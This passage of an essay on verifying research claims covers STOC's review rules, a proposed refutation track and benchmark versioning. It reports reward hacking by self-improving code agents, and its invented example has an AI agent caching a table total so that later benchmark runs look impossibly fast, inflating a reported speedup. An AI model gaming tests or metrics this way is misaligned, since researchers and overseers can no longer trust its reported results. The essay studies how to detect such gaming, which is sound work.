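Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video but may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A video is evidence that an author understands the work, but the quality of the talk doesn't establish whether the proof is correct.

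Despite its limit on submissions, STOC lists 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours in total. The committee calls the rules experiments, and there are no results yet because STOC's *Call for Papers* schedules decisions for 1 February 2027. Even then, it will be hard to tell which rule made a difference, since all of them apply to every paper.

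### After publication

Independent reruns can catch errors that authors and reviewers missed, but people who read the original paper may not see the correction. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, whose paper has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results couldn't be reproduced, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Even a formal critique may get little attention. One published in the journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

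Version numbers make corrections easier to follow. When Scaling Intelligence Lab updated KernelBench, it made many tasks longer because some had been so short that the time needed to start a kernel hid differences in speed. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. Speedups on the two versions can't be compared directly, so readers need to know which version produced each result.

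In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences create a track for refutations and critiques. Experts would review each critique, and the original authors could take part. Critics would get credit for work that now often ends up on social media, and authors would have some protection against unfounded accusations.

The proposed conference track for refutations has not been tried, and some of the people proposing it have written refutations that would suit it. It would also correct errors late, since someone would have to find the error, write a paper and wait for the next conference. But it could catch errors that take months to uncover, which reviewers with a few weeks can't be expected to find.

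### Delay and gaming

Strict review delays true results. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long the check takes and how much harm it prevents. Suppose that one in 20 claims is false, and that each false claim wastes two days for each of 50 researchers, or 100 working days in total. Spending one day checking each of the 20 claims takes 20 days, so it saves time overall. If each check takes ten days, the total is 200 days, and checking is worthwhile only if the team can reserve it for the most suspicious results.

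Strict checks can also reject good work, as the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified did, which is a reason to allow appeals and to review the checks themselves for errors. Delay matters less if researchers can share a result during review, as at STOC, provided they don't announce it as established.

A second objection is that systems will learn to game any hardened metric, and this does happen. Scaling Intelligence Lab found that after it patched old exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the share of attempts that improved only on the public tests rose from 26.4% after ten optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

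Those figures suggest that gaming gets worse the longer a system can practise against the same metric, so limiting the number of attempts and saving a hidden test for the end should help. Hardening is useful even if it never ends, because each repair stops an exploit.

### One claim, checked in order

In this invented example, an AI agent writes a program that adds up all the numbers in a 4 GB table. The team reports that it takes 2.5 ms, compared with 6 ms for the standard program. The agent's program adds up the table once, saves the total and returns it on later runs. Its three test runs took 7 ms, 0.25 ms and 0.25 ms, which average 2.5 ms. The table is too big for the processor's cache, and the processor can read 2 TB per second, so any run that reads the whole table takes at least 2 ms.

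| Check | Working time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the metric: average time over three runs, with a correct total each time | 1 hour | The program passes |
| Try a trivial program that always returns zero | 10 minutes | It fails, so the metric looks sound |
| Compare the average with the hardware limit | 1 minute | 2.5 ms is above the 2 ms limit, so the program passes |
| Compare each run with the hardware limit | 1 minute | Two runs are impossibly fast |
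| Use a new table for each run | 1 hour | The second and third totals are wrong |

Checking the results against the hardware limit stops the claim after about an hour and a quarter of work, but only if the team looks at the individual runs. Testing a trivial program that repeated its previous answer would have exposed the flaw sooner. If the team had saved only the average, changing the table would have caught the error, but it would have taken another hour.

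Without the saved total, the program takes 7 ms and is slower than the standard one, so the team has no speedup to announce. A reviewer who saw only the paper would have had no reason to doubt the 2.5 ms. A reviewer or an outsider with the code might find the problem in a day, but if they found it after publication, the team would have to withdraw the claim.
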